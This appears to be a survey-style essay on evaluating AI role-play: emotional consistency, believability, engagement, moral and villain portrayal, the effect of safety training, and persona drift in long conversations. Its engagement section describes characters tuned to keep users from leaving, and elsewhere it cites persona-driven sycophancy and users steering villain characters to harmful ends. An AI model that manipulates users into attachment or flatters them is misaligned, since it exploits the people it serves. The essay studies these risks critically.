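Every model matched the script's emotions less well when it was told which character to play. When GPT-3.5 played Joey from *Friends*, it mostly shifted towards neutral, joy and surprise, and seldom used negative emotions. Feng and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may have made the models too cheerful, or that the models follow profiles that stress a character's good qualities. These are all old models, so the scores are weak evidence of how current ones would do.

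The drop may also be weaker evidence about role-playing than it seems. Neutral lines make up 45% of the short conversations. Without partial credit, a model that answered "neutral" every time would score about 0.27, assuming the tested lines have the same mix. With the RoleLLM prompt, four of the seven models scored below that. A model with no character to play can score fairly well with bland replies, and trying to play Joey raises the risk of showing the wrong emotion.

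The test also relies on the emotion the model names, which may not be the one its line conveys. A model could write a mild complaint and label it anger. The script records only one choice by the writers, who might have made Joey hurt instead of angry in the same scene.

Some evidence suggests that getting the emotion right improves a character's lines. The researchers measured how close GPT-3.5's lines were in meaning to the originals, where 1 is the closest match. The RoleLLM prompt raised the score from 0.208 to 0.230 even though the emotions became less accurate, so it had captured something of how the character talks but not the character's feelings. When the researchers also told the model the correct emotion, the score rose to 0.289.

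Training on real dialogue helped more than prompting. Llama 3 8B scored 0.408 with the RoleLLM prompt, and between 0.454 and 0.499 after training on part of the *Friends* data. But the training made the six characters too similar, while the prompts had usually exaggerated their differences.

### Patterns of feeling over many lines

A pattern over hundreds of lines from the script is a better standard than a single line. Feng and colleagues count how often each emotion follows another when the same character next speaks. Joey, for example, might stay angry for several lines where his friend Chandler returns to neutral. They make one table of these counts from the script and another from the model's replies, then measure the divergence between them, which is zero when the tables match.

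The results were mixed. With the RoleLLM prompt, GPT-4o's divergence rose from 1.30 to 1.67, so its emotional pattern became less like the characters'. For Doubao-character, a model built for role-play, divergence fell from 1.41 to 1.19. *MECoT* applies a similar idea to generating dialogue, using a table of transitions weighted by personality to help choose the character's next emotion.

Hester has no script, so an evaluator could ask five people to read her profile and write her next line in each of several scenes, then accept any feeling that at least two of them expressed in their lines. If three people write her as angry that Daniel's boat is late and two write her as frightened, the evaluator would accept either feeling but reject a cheerful reply.

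### Carrying a feeling forward

A model can choose a suitable feeling for every reply and still forget it by the next scene. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this "emotional amnesia" in *Sentipolis*. In their example, Bob and Alice have an argument, and the next time they meet, they behave as if it never happened.

Their system runs a simulated town of 25 characters and gives each one an emotional state that lasts between conversations. The state consists of three numbers from −1 to 1, for pleasure, energy and control, the same dimensions as in EmoCharacter. A language model adjusts the numbers after each exchange, and again when the character reflects on its memories. Between these updates, the feelings fade by half every two hours:

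state after *t* hours = starting state × 2^(−*t*/2)

If a quarrel with Daniel at noon lowers Hester's pleasure to −0.8, it will be −0.4 at two o'clock and −0.2 at four. The system turns the numbers into a written description of her mood and adds it to the prompt. It also stores feelings with memories, so remembering the quarrel can bring back some of the anger.

Fu and colleagues compared this with an older design that has memory but no lasting emotional state. Each simulation covered 12 hours of the town's day. Three judge models gave scores from 0 to 10. The table shows the average of their scores, first without the emotional state and then with it.

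| Model playing the characters | Empathy | Emotional continuity | Believability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5.2 → 6.7 | 2.3 → 6.6 | 5.0 → 8.2 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 5.9 → 5.6 | 5.4 → 5.9 | 5.3 → 7.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.1 → 6.3 | 2.3 → 4.9 | 5.4 → 4.4 |

Average continuity improved for all three models, though one judge gave Grok a slightly lower score than before. A single score for emotion would mislead, because the other measures did not all improve. Grok's characters kept their own moods better but became slightly less responsive to other people's, perhaps because the model gave too much weight to the description of its character's mood. GPT-4o-mini's characters became more consistent and more empathetic but less believable. Fu and colleagues think this small model treated the description as an instruction to overact.

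The characters also became slightly more likely to break social norms, such as by being rude. The researchers see this as realistic, since people in a bad mood do behave worse. An angry Hester who snaps at a visitor may well be truer to life than a polite one. But no result could count against the system if better manners are treated as social skill and worse manners as realism. The rubric should list in advance the lapses that a character's mood would excuse.

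Three human annotators also scored a sample. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.87 for continuity, 0.81 for believability and 0.58 for empathy. People apparently agree more easily on whether an emotion has lasted than on whether a reply is kind.

An evaluator can test the same thing without a town. The user insults Daniel, talks about the weather for a few messages, then asks Hester for a favour. If she agrees warmly, the model has probably lost track of her mood. If she is still shouting about a small slight, the model has maintained her anger but made it too strong, and a score for continuity alone would not reflect that error.

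### Where the idea of believability comes from

In the early 1990s, Joseph Bates and the Oz Project at Carnegie Mellon University were trying to create interactive dramas, in which users would take part in a story instead of watching it. The other characters therefore had to be convincing in conversation. Bates's 1994 paper, *The role of emotion in believable agents*, cites books by animators, including *Disney Animation: The Illusion of Life*. *Believable Agents*, an overview of believable characters, quotes Bates as writing that they "provide the illusion of life, thus permitting the audience's suspension of disbelief".

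Emotion was central to this idea. *Building Emotional Characters for Interactive Drama*, another paper from the project, notes that readers find unemotional characters in novels flat and predicts the same for characters run by a computer.

By this standard, a character doesn't have to pass for a real person, so even a cartoon mouse can be believable. A post on the blog Grand Text Auto (2005) states that "characters are not realistic human beings". Its writer doubts that an accurate model of how people think would produce a believable character by itself.

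CharacterBench puts more emphasis on realism. It groups human-likeness and engagement under believability, which it defines as the realism that virtual characters show in conversation. Realism and audience expectations hardly differ for Hester, who is meant to be an ordinary woman, but they do for a ship's computer. An audience would expect clipped, mechanical answers from it, and the human-likeness scale gives mechanical answers 2 out of 5.

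### Natural but dull, gripping but unnatural

A more human-like reply can be less engaging, because people are often dull. If the user asks Hester how her night was, "Quiet. Slept some" sounds like her but gives him little reason to keep talking. "Ask not of my night! The sea whispered three names, and the last was yours!" would make most people want to know more, but it doesn't sound like Hester or any other lighthouse keeper in Maine.

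The engagement scale sometimes hides this difference, because a reply can earn a 4 either by being interesting and extending the conversation or by clearly reflecting the profile. The reply about the whispering sea might earn a 4 for the first reason, and "Quiet. No steamships" for the second. An evaluator who sees only the score can't tell a dull reply that fits Hester's profile from an interesting one that doesn't.

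Human-likeness also means different things in different studies. *Unveiling the Secrets of Engaging Conversations* (2024), a study of what keeps people talking to role-playing characters, measures it by whether the character expresses personal preferences, feelings or opinions. Hester could fail this test even if she spent a whole conversation reporting the tide naturally and accurately, while an opinionated character could pass with stilted sentences. The study scores empathy, proactivity and consistency with the profile separately.

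### What the lowest human-likeness grade meant

The table shows how many of each model's replies human raters gave 1 out of 5 for believability. Claude 3 Opus received a large share of these lowest grades compared with the other models.

| Model | Human-likeness | Engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 117 of 282 (41%) | 92 of 273 (34%) |
| GPT-4 | 26 of 238 (11%) | 20 of 229 (9%) |
| MiniMax | 20 of 246 (8%) | 20 of 236 (8%) |
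| GLM-4 | 19 of 250 (8%) | 11 of 260 (4%) |
| CharacterGLM | 15 of 238 (6%) | 24 of 236 (10%) |
| CharacterYuyan | 13 of 247 (5%) | 12 of 239 (5%) |
| Baichuan-NPC | 5 of 241 (2%) | 11 of 241 (5%) |

The raters gave 41% of Claude 3 Opus's replies the lowest grade, which the paper's appendix reserves for replies that are ungrammatical or incoherent. A fluent reply in a robotic style gets a 2. The result is surprising because Claude 3 Opus was one of the strongest models of early 2024.

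The paper doesn't explain Claude's poor result. The conversations were in Chinese, and Claude may have written Chinese less smoothly than the Chinese companies' models did. The limit of 15 characters per reply could have produced clipped, broken sentences, but GPT-4 and GLM-4 had the same limit and did much better. Zhou and colleagues print no example of a lowest-grade reply because, they say, such replies often fail at basic fluency, so readers can't check either explanation.

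Claude rarely got the lowest grade on some other dimensions, such as empathetic responsiveness (5 of 150 replies). But that scale has no grade for incoherence, so a garbled sentence that named the right feeling could still pass.

The gap nearly disappeared when the benchmark's own judge model scored the models' replies to the test set. In Chinese, Claude 3 Opus averaged 2.95 for human-likeness and Baichuan-NPC averaged 2.93. This may be partly because the judge agrees only moderately with people on believability, and partly because an average includes all the grades, so Baichuan-NPC could have had few 1s but many 2s. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later Anthropic model, scored 3.44, the highest in the study. The 117 low grades are a reason to examine what went wrong in those replies, but they are weak evidence about how human Claude models sound.

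### Signs of machine writing

The grade for robotic style is more useful to a developer because Zhou and colleagues list what to look for: encyclopaedic answers, slogans, bullet points, pointless detail and overly formal language. Their engagement scale also gives lower scores for clichés, a flat tone and abrupt changes of subject. The judges in Sentipolis penalise replies that are too formal or seem to follow a template.

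| Sign | How it might appear in Hester |
|---|---|
| Encyclopaedic answer | "Fog consists of water droplets suspended near the ground." |
| Slogan | "The sea teaches us all to be brave!" |
| Stock phrase | "I'm always here for you" in every sad conversation |
| Repeated pattern | "Fog today. And you?", then "Bread's done. And you?" |
| Abrupt change of mood | She curses Daniel in one reply and hums happily in the next |

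The last three usually show only across several replies, like the closing questions in the DynSess example.

But writing that seems mechanical can also suit the character. In one CharacterBench example, Wei Yan, an imperial bodyguard in Song dynasty China, says his talks with the royal family "mainly revolve around state affairs and how to strengthen palace security". The raters gave this a 2 for mechanical style. The answer does sound mechanical, but his profile describes him as concise, formal and serious, and says he conveys only necessary information, so a livelier answer might have been less faithful.

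Some repeated patterns belong to the character, such as Hester's short sentences or a catchphrase. To tell these from the model's own habits, the evaluator can run the same messages with several very different profiles. If Hester, Cleopatra and a pirate all end their replies with a question, the habit comes from the model. A pattern that appears only in Hester's replies, such as speaking in fragments, probably comes from her profile.

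### Engagement and attachment

CharacterBench defines engagement partly as the user's emotional connection with the character. One objection is that the score rewards attachment instead of fidelity. If the user says, "I'd best be going," Hester might answer, "Go on, then. Mind the path." A character written to hold his attention might say, "Must you? It's so lonely here without you." The second reply creates a stronger bond and gives him a reason to stay, but it is out of character for Hester. A developer who trained a model to raise its engagement score could end up with characters who all try to keep the user from leaving.

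The paper's examples partly answer this. One of the top-scoring replies for engagement comes from a greedy internet café owner who slows the connection so that customers pay for more time. When the user is appalled, he replies, "What's wrong with making money off them?" Few users would grow attached to him, but he is entertaining and true to his profile. The lowest-scoring example is an astronaut, a brave and trustworthy hero, who says that he has no enemies because he is too busy exploring space. According to his profile, he shows his adversaries no mercy, which is probably why the raters marked him down. An unpleasant character can therefore score higher than a likeable one, partly because fidelity to the profile affects the grade.

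It is also worth measuring whether people enjoy talking to a character. Bates judged characters by their effect on an audience, and a game has failed if its villain bores everyone, even if he matches his profile in every detail.

This defence works for CharacterBench because its raters judge one reply at a time and have no relationship with the character. It is much weaker when the score comes from how long users stay or how often they return. Those measures can't distinguish a user who enjoys Hester's company from one who feels guilty about leaving her, so they should be reported separately from fidelity, as warmth should.

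An evaluator can check a judge for the same bias by writing a reserved and a clinging version of the goodbye, then having the judge score both against two profiles, Hester's and a needy character's. The reserved version should score higher with Hester's profile, and the clinging version with the needy character's. If the clinging version scores higher both times, the judge is rewarding attachment.

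## Testing moral behaviour

Some tests of moral behaviour check whether the model stays decent whatever the profile says, while others check whether it can play an immoral character. CharacterBench's morality scores come from the first kind of test, and those of a newer benchmark, Moral RolePlay, come from the second. If Hester's profile makes her a wrecker who lures ships onto the rocks, and she refuses to light the lamp, saying "No. Let her strike," the model fails the first kind of test but passes the second.

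| Hester's reply | Stays decent | Plays the wrecker faithfully |
|---|---|---|
| "No. Let her strike." | no | yes |
| "It's lit. There are men aboard." | yes | no |
| "Lamp's my business. Go home." | yes | yes |
| "I'll drown them all! And you next, you worm!" | no | no |

The third reply passes both tests. It doesn't approve of any crime, but anyone who knows the profile can guess what she has in mind. The last reply fails both, because it threatens the user and a woman who wrecks ships in secret would be unlikely to shout about it. Adding the two columns together would give the first two replies the same score, although only the first sounds like a wrecker.

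A single profile can require a model to be menacing in some situations and restrained in others. *RoleFUZZER* (2026), which tests whether models follow the description of a role, includes a fantasy villain called Lord Malachar the Undying. He must stay menacing and contemptuous, and a friendly reply counts as a breach. But if the user says the safeword "lantern", the model should calm or pause the scene while staying lightly in character. An evaluator can check whether the model stays menacing until the safeword and shows restraint afterwards.

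### Staying decent whatever the profile says

CharacterBench's nine categories of toxic message cover insults, discrimination, crime, physical injury, harm to mental health, violations of privacy or property, unethical conduct, politics and pornography. For each category, Zhou and colleagues also wrote 50 to 200 immoral character settings, which they added to the characters' profiles. The tests of morality stability and morality robustness draw on the same messages, but only the robustness test uses the immoral settings.

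Comparing the two results therefore gives a rough idea of how an immoral profile affects a model. The effect seems to have been very small, as the raters marked 15.4% of replies as unsafe when the profile was immoral and 14.6% when it wasn't.

Zhou and colleagues take high morality scores as a sign that models can reliably give safe replies. But the models may have ignored the immoral settings, or the settings may have had little to do with the messages that followed. A scale with only two grades, safe and unsafe, can't distinguish a model playing a villain who chooses to say nothing unsafe from a model that has stopped playing the villain.

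PersonaGym's toxicity control task has the same limitation. Claude 3 Haiku scored well on it while resisting its personas. *PsyAgent* (2026) reports that Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, scored 4.77 out of 5 on this task but only 2.65 to 2.80 on the other four. A model that can barely play a character will rarely play a toxic one, so a high toxicity control score means little without a fidelity score.

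Moral tests should cover kind characters as well as wicked ones. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) found that a persona's agreeableness reliably predicts sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. If Hester's profile made her warm and eager to please, she might approve of a bad plan that she would otherwise dismiss.

### Playing heroes and villains

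Moral RolePlay measures how faithfully models play characters at four moral levels. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took scenes from CoSER's collection of novels and had Gemini 2.5 Pro label each character with a moral level and several traits from a list of 77. Villains made up only 2.6% of the characters, so they built a test of 800 characters, with 200 at each level. The model being tested receives the character's profile, the scene and an instruction to perform as an expert actor. Other language models then look for places where its portrayal departs from the character.

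The table gives the average score across all the models.

| Level | Characters | Average fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moral paragons, such as Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables* | 3.21 |
| 2 | People with flaws who mean well | 3.14 |
| 3 | Egoists, who put their own interests first but may not wish anyone harm | 2.71 |
| 4 | Villains, who set out to harm others, such as the boy king Joffrey Baratheon | 2.62 |

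The scores fall at every step, but most of the drop comes between flawed, well-meaning people and egoists. Among the models whose results Yi and colleagues list for this step, the drop ranges from 0.24 for DeepSeek V3.1 in its reasoning mode to 0.65 for Qwen3-Max. From egoists to malicious characters, scores fall by only another 0.09 on average.

The pattern does not depend on how the prompt addresses the model. The average for villains was 2.61 with "You are the character" and 2.60 with "You are playing the role". In both versions, the biggest drop was again at the step to egoists.

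### Working out a score

The raters give each inconsistency between 1 and 5 deduction points, depending on how serious it is. The character's score is then:

*S* = 5 − 0.5*D* − 0.1*D*ₘ + 0.15*T*

Here *D* is the total number of deduction points, *D*ₘ is the largest single deduction, and *T* is the number of times the character speaks. The last term compensates characters who speak more often and so have more chances to make a mistake.

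In one scene, Maeve, a manipulative fairy queen, tries to get into the tower of Erawan, a suspicious and ruthless king. Claude Opus 4.1, in its reasoning mode, turned their battle of wits into a shouting match. Maeve lost 5 points for casually giving away where a key was and 3 for snarling with rage, so *D* is 8 and *D*ₘ is 5. If she speaks six times, her score is:

*S* = 5 − 4 − 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4

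GLM-4.6 gave her calculated smiles and subtle provocations, and she lost only 4 points, for one reckless move. With six turns again, her score is:

*S* = 5 − 2 − 0.4 + 0.9 = 3.5

Claude's version is like the last reply in Hester's table. It is more openly hostile than GLM's but a worse portrayal, so making a villain nastier doesn't necessarily make her more faithful. Yi and colleagues suggest that safety training discourages deceptive language more than plain aggression, which would explain the shouting. This explanation is a guess, since one scene can't show why a model wrote what it did.

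Paragons scored 0.59 higher than villains on average. Under the formula, one extra deduction point lowers the score by 0.5, or by 0.6 if it also raises the largest deduction. The gap therefore amounts to only about one deduction point, while a serious lapse incurs five. Speaking four fewer times would also lower the score by 0.6, so an evaluator should check that the villains had as many lines as the paragons before treating the gap as a loss of fidelity.

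### Reasoning and general ability

Yi and colleagues compared seven models that can either answer at once or write out their reasoning first, and found that reasoning did not improve role-play on average. The average score for paragons was 3.23 either way, while the average for villains fell slightly with reasoning, from 2.59 to 2.57. The effect varied by model. With reasoning, DeepSeek V3.1's villain score rose from 2.71 to 2.82, and Qwen3-Max's fell from 2.48 to 2.33.

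*Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability* (2025) also found that step-by-step reasoning may make role-playing worse. The effect may depend more on what the model reasons about than on whether it reasons. Yang and colleagues brought their models' decisions closer to the persona with their three questions, which were all about the character's traits and how to act on them.

A model's general chatbot ranking is also a poor predictor of how well it plays villains. Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by people's votes on their answers. GLM-4.6 played villains best but was only tenth on Arena, while Claude Opus 4.1 in its reasoning mode shared first place on Arena but ranked 14th at playing villains. Across the 18 models, counting reasoning modes separately, the rank correlation between Arena and villain scores works out at about −0.02, where zero means no relation.

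All 18 models were strong and had similar Arena scores, from 1380 to 1451, so this result doesn't show that general ability is irrelevant. A much weaker chatbot would probably play villains worse. But a developer choosing among the leading models can't assume that the most popular one will write the best antagonist. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so their ranking is now mainly of historical interest.

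### Which parts of a profile matter

An immoral character may be hard to play for reasons other than its morality, such as being less famous or having a vaguer profile. *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (Jun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) separates three possible influences: whether the model already knows the character, how the profile is laid out, and whether the character is moral.

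They wrote profiles for 211 characters, 109 from well-known films, series and games and 102 new. Every profile had the same 28 fields, from age and appearance to goals and moral principles. A second version gave the same information in continuous prose. GPT-4o rated each character's morality from 1 to 10, and those rated 5 or less counted as immoral, giving 106 moral and 105 immoral characters. Three people labelled a sample of 40 profiles, and their majority verdict matched GPT-4o's for 90% of them.

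Five openly available models then played the characters in PersonaGym's interviews and in CoSER's scenes with several characters. GPT-4o scored both.

The character's fame and the profile's layout made little difference to scores. On PersonaGym, scores for known and new characters differed by at most 0.07 points, as did scores for the two layouts. On CoSER, new characters scored somewhat higher than known ones, but the difference was statistically significant for only one of the five models, and neither layout was consistently better. However, all the profiles were detailed, averaging roughly 550 to 620 words. Given only five sentences about a character such as Hester, a model might do much worse than it would with a famous character, whose missing details it could fill in from memory.

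Every model's scores differed between moral and immoral characters. The table shows how much lower or higher the immoral characters scored. PersonaGym scores go up to 5 and CoSER scores up to 100.

| Model | PersonaGym, overall | Toxicity control only | Average of the other four tasks | CoSER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −0.35 | −1.88 | +0.03 | −6.00 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.33 | −1.48 | −0.05 | −8.40 |
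| Mistral Small 3.2 | −0.32 | −1.27 | −0.08 | −5.89 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | −0.20 | −1.22 | +0.05 | −6.53 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.29 | −1.32 | −0.02 | −9.22 |

In Jun and colleagues' breakdown of the PersonaGym scores, nearly all of the gap comes from toxicity control, the task that deducts points for toxic replies. On the other four tasks, immoral characters scored about as well as moral ones. Qwen3-8B had the largest loss on toxicity control, yet it scored slightly higher for consistency with immoral personas (4.73) than with moral ones (4.61). These results are what one would expect from a model that plays nasty characters faithfully and loses points for it, although Jun and colleagues present both gaps as a loss of role-playing quality.

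The CoSER gap is better evidence of a real difficulty, because none of CoSER's three scores is for good behaviour. One of them, character fidelity, measures how well a scene reflects the characters' profiles. It was between 5 and 11 points lower for immoral scenes, those in which at least two of the three characters are immoral. However, these scenes may also have more quarrels and schemes to keep track of, which could account for some of the gap.

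The size of the largest CoSER gap is uncertain. The main results list DeepSeek V3.2's loss as 9.22 points, but the three scores in the appendix average to a loss of 5.22 points.

### Turning heroes into villains

Comparing different characters always leaves room for other explanations, so Jun and colleagues also had Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrite each profile with its moral content reversed. The rewrite kept the name, age and other personal details, and stayed as close as possible to the original in length, style and number of facts. In Hester's case, "She rows out in gales to save sailors" might become "She rows out in gales to rob them."

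| Change | Model | PersonaGym | CoSER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral to immoral | Qwen3-235B | −0.82 | −22.17 |
| Moral to immoral | DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.62 | −19.89 |
| Immoral to moral | Qwen3-235B | +0.26 | +3.47 |
| Immoral to moral | DeepSeek V3.2 | +0.34 | +1.79 |

The scores changed with the moral content even though the character's identity stayed the same. This makes it unlikely that the immoral characters in the original set just happened to be harder to play.

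But the two directions are far from equal. Qwen3-235B scored 15.89 on CoSER for heroes rewritten as immoral, well below its 29.66 for characters who had been immoral from the start. The instructions to Claude may be part of the reason, since they asked for someone "unethical, cruel, antisocial", whereas the original immoral group included anyone rated 5 or below, some of whom were probably only selfish or rough. What a model learned about a well-known hero in training also contradicts a cruel profile.

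The researchers then reversed a single field, such as the character's goal, and left everything else unchanged. For moral characters, this lowered the CoSER score by 12.11 points with Qwen3-235B and 14.70 with DeepSeek. The contradiction this creates in the profile can't fully explain the drop. A gentle, loyal person who suddenly wants to do harm could confuse a model, but giving an immoral character a good goal creates a similar clash, and that raised the scores slightly.

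### Is safety training the cause?

Yi and colleagues believe that safety training makes models bad at playing villains. Developers train models to be honest, helpful and harmless, and playing a villain requires the opposite. The explanation is plausible, and the best evidence for it comes from Jun and colleagues, who tested OLMo 3.1 32B at three stages of its training.

A chatbot first learns from examples of good answers. In preference training, it then sees pairs of answers and learns to favour the better one. OLMo's last stage trains it on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. These were its scores on CoSER:

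| Stage | Overall, moral | Overall, immoral | Character fidelity, moral | Character fidelity, immoral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After example answers | 19.70 | 15.37 | 15.88 | 13.44 |
| After preference training | 25.42 | 17.79 | 16.67 | 7.01 |
| After checkable tasks | 26.81 | 20.28 | 15.24 | 7.58 |

Jun and colleagues give the overall gap as 4.53 before preference training and 7.63 after it, although the two averages from before it differ by only 4.33. More strikingly, preference training slightly raised the fidelity score for moral characters and cut the score for immoral ones by almost half. Both sets of scores come from the same model, before and after one training stage, so differences between companies or model sizes can't explain the change.

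The result still doesn't establish that safety training caused the gap. More than half of the overall gap existed before preference training. The example answers may have taught safety, which could explain part of that earlier gap, but villains may also be harder to write. Jun and colleagues point out that immoral profiles contain more conflict, manipulation and harm. Unlike Jean Valjean, who can usually say what he means, a manipulative character has to want one thing, say another and remember what the other person believes.

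Preference training also teaches more than safety. If people prefer pleasant answers, the model becomes more pleasant in general. Han and colleagues compared self-report questionnaire answers from models trained to follow instructions with those from models trained only to predict text. The instruction-trained models scored about half a standard deviation higher on agreeableness, and they also scored as more open and less anxious. If general pleasantness is the problem, a developer who removed all safety training would still have trouble getting the model to play villains.

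The results for individual traits also don't fit the safety explanation neatly. On average, Yi and colleagues' models lost 3.41 points on negative traits and 3.16 on positive ones. But they lost about as many points on "Loyal", which no safety rule forbids, as on "Manipulative". The loss was 3.43 points for loyal paragons, 3.39 for manipulative villains and 3.74 for loyal villains, though there were only 23 loyal villains. Each character has several traits, so these figures can't show whether "Loyal", "Manipulative" or some other trait caused the loss.

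The largest fall came at the step to selfish characters, who are not necessarily malicious, rather than at the next step, to villains, who set out to hurt people. This also suggests that the problem is not mainly a reluctance to portray harm. Yi and colleagues reply that training for helpfulness suppresses selfish behaviour too. That may be true, but it is a claim about helpfulness more than about safety.

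They also report that Claude models, which have a reputation for strong safety training, play villains disproportionately badly. The drop in a model's score from paragons to villains measures this better than its villain score alone, because a model might play every character poorly.

| Model | Fall without reasoning | Fall with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
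| Grok 4 Fast | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.46 | 0.62 |

The Claude models are near the top of this table, but Grok 4 Fast falls about as far. The order also changes when the models reason first, so these differences are a weak basis for ranking companies by how much their safety training interferes.

### What models say and what they choose

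Safety training may affect a model less when it plays a character than when it speaks in its ordinary voice. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) used 54 trait scales with a morally harmful end. The researchers asked the model for 150 replies at each end of a scale and needed at least ten that strongly showed the trait. When told to show the trait, the model produced fewer than ten such replies at the harmful end of 18 scales. It fell short on 5 scales when given a character to play instead, and on none when given both the character and the trait.

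Models can also state a villain's values. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Qwen3 with a questionnaire about moral values while they played eight toxic personas. The models answered in character, giving little weight to care and fairness.

Answering a questionnaire takes less than acting on the answers. Lai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *RoleCDE*, gave models nearly 24,000 dilemmas in which the values of a role conflict with ordinary ethics. The model chooses one of two actions and explains why. A judge model then puts the answer in one of four groups: it follows the role firmly, follows the role after weighing both sides, follows ethics after weighing both sides, or follows ethics firmly. The main score is the share of answers in the first two groups:

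role-consistent share = (firm role + weighed role) / all answers

Across 17 models, the share ranged from 13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 59% for GPT-4.1, and it was above half for only five. Making the dilemmas harder changed little.

Lai and colleagues conclude that models fall back on ordinary morality even when they are playing a role. The low shares may also reflect how the test defines the role's values. Most of the roles are ordinary people, such as a trade compliance officer who has to decide whether to report a minor problem that would delay an urgent shipment. GPT-4o wrote each role's values to directly oppose the ethical ones. But reporting problems is a compliance officer's job, so the ethical choice is in character for this role, and the same may be true for many of the others.

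The large differences between models are more informative. GPT-4.1 sided with the role more than four times as often as Claude Haiku 4.5, and a flaw in the questions can't easily explain that gap because all the models faced the same dilemmas. Differences in training probably explain it, although RoleCDE can't show which part of the training is responsible.

### Judges with the same training

Language models scored the portrayals in both Moral RolePlay and the profile study, and these judges have had similar safety training to the models they scored. A judge trained to reject cruelty might mark down a cruel line even when it suits the character. Villain portrayals would then score lower than they should, and safety training would be distorting the scores as well as the portrayals.

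Jun and colleagues offer two answers. First, they changed how the models choose their words, which narrowed the gap, and they argue that a judge biased towards kindness would have scored the resulting villains lower, not higher. Second, they asked people to rate a sample, with instructions not to reward or penalise a character's moral attitudes. Scenes with mostly moral characters still scored higher on a five-point scale, at 3.19 against 2.69 for Qwen3-8B and 3.63 against 3.39 for Mistral Small.

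So judge bias probably doesn't fully explain the CoSER gap. The human check was small, with only one person rating each sample, so it can't show how much of the gap might come from that bias.

Preference training made OLMo play villains less faithfully, and similar training may well have done the same to other models. It is unknown how much of this effect came from the safety examples. To test this directly, researchers could train two copies of one model on the same preference data, leaving the safety examples out for one copy, and have people score how faithfully each copy plays villains.

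### What should a model do with a villain?

Yi and colleagues want models to play villains well. A timid antagonist makes for a bad story, and they argue that models that can't portray deceit or selfishness will also be less useful in education and social science. For example, a trainee negotiator would learn little from a simulated hostage-taker who apologises. They would keep safety training but want it to distinguish fictional villainy from content that does real harm.

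Some evidence suggests that this distinction is workable. Jun and colleagues ran a safety classifier over the lines their characters spoke on CoSER. With the models' normal settings, it flagged only 0.30% of the immoral characters' lines for Qwen3-8B and 0.22% for Mistral Small. Apparently, most of what a villain says in a story is safe by such a classifier's standards.

CharacterBench takes the opposite position, at least in its scoring, and fails any reply that approves of a crime, however well it suits the character. The low rates understate the case for this, because the characters in those scenes were talking to other models. Jun and colleagues warn that a malicious user could steer an immoral character towards harmful ends, and that the risk grows as models play such characters better. They also checked one line at a time, which can't show whether a long conversation gradually persuades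 someone or makes cruelty seem normal. That matters for companion apps, where some users are young and treat the character as a friend.

Evaluators could resolve much of the disagreement by asking who could be hurt. Hester's "Let her strike" endangers nobody, because the ship is fictional. If she were as cold to a user in real distress, the reply's fit with her profile would not excuse it. Both replies would fail on CharacterBench's scale and might pass on a pure fidelity score.

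An evaluator can therefore score fidelity within the story and, separately, whether a reply could harm anyone outside it. A test of Hester the wrecker might include twenty scenes about ships and storms, and five in which the user drops the story and says he is frightened. In the first twenty, a sudden change of heart lowers the fidelity score. In the other five, the model should stop being cruel to the user, even if it has to break character.

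## Testing whether the character lasts through long conversations

A test that ends after ten messages would miss persona drift that appears later in a conversation. For example, a user asks Hester early on about last night's storm, and she says, "Loud. Lamp stayed lit." Over the next hundred messages, she helps him plan a wedding meal, write a toast and convert a recipe for forty guests. When he then asks about another storm, she replies, "What a night! Strong winds can be dangerous, so here are some tips for staying safe." The model has stopped following her profile, even though the full profile is still in the input.

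### Two chatbots and eight rounds

In *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave two chatbots a persona each and let them talk to each other. Popular models of the time, such as LLaMA2-chat-70B, drifted significantly from their personas within eight rounds.

The researchers suggest that attention decay is part of the cause. A model uses attention to weigh earlier text when it chooses the next word. The weights add up to one, so each new message tends to leave a smaller share for the profile. If the model weighted all words equally, Hester's 43-word profile would get half of the attention after 43 words of conversation, but only 1% after about 4,250. Real models weight words very unequally, so these figures only illustrate how a longer conversation can reduce the profile's share.

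Two chatbots also influence each other, which makes the result harder to interpret. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), models debated controversial topics for 20 turns. A model debating a copy of itself settled into its own characteristic style, whatever the topic. When two different models debated, they influenced each other's style unequally. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, which picked up habits such as commenting on the discussion itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. If Hester turned chatty after eight rounds with another chatbot, the cause could be the length of the conversation or the other chatbot's influence.

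### Asking the same questions along the way

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, replaced the second chatbot with user messages fixed in advance. Seven models played eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. In some conversations, the user interviewed the character about its life. In others, the user asked for help with tasks taken from real chatbot use, such as a shortbread recipe or a four-day trip to Lyon. Each model wrote all of its character's replies, so no one else's writing helped it stay in character.

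The researchers cut each conversation at ten evenly spaced points, from before the first message to the end, and asked the same test questions at each point. They asked each question in a copy of the conversation, then discarded the copy. No conversation therefore contained the same test question twice, which removed any reason to reply "I already answered that", as some people did in PICon's retest.

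A judge model scored the replies in the conversations for style, staying in role and knowledge of the character's background. All three scores fell as the conversations went on, and they fell further when the user asked for help with tasks. Every conversation fitted within the model's input limit, so the drop was not caused by exceeding it.

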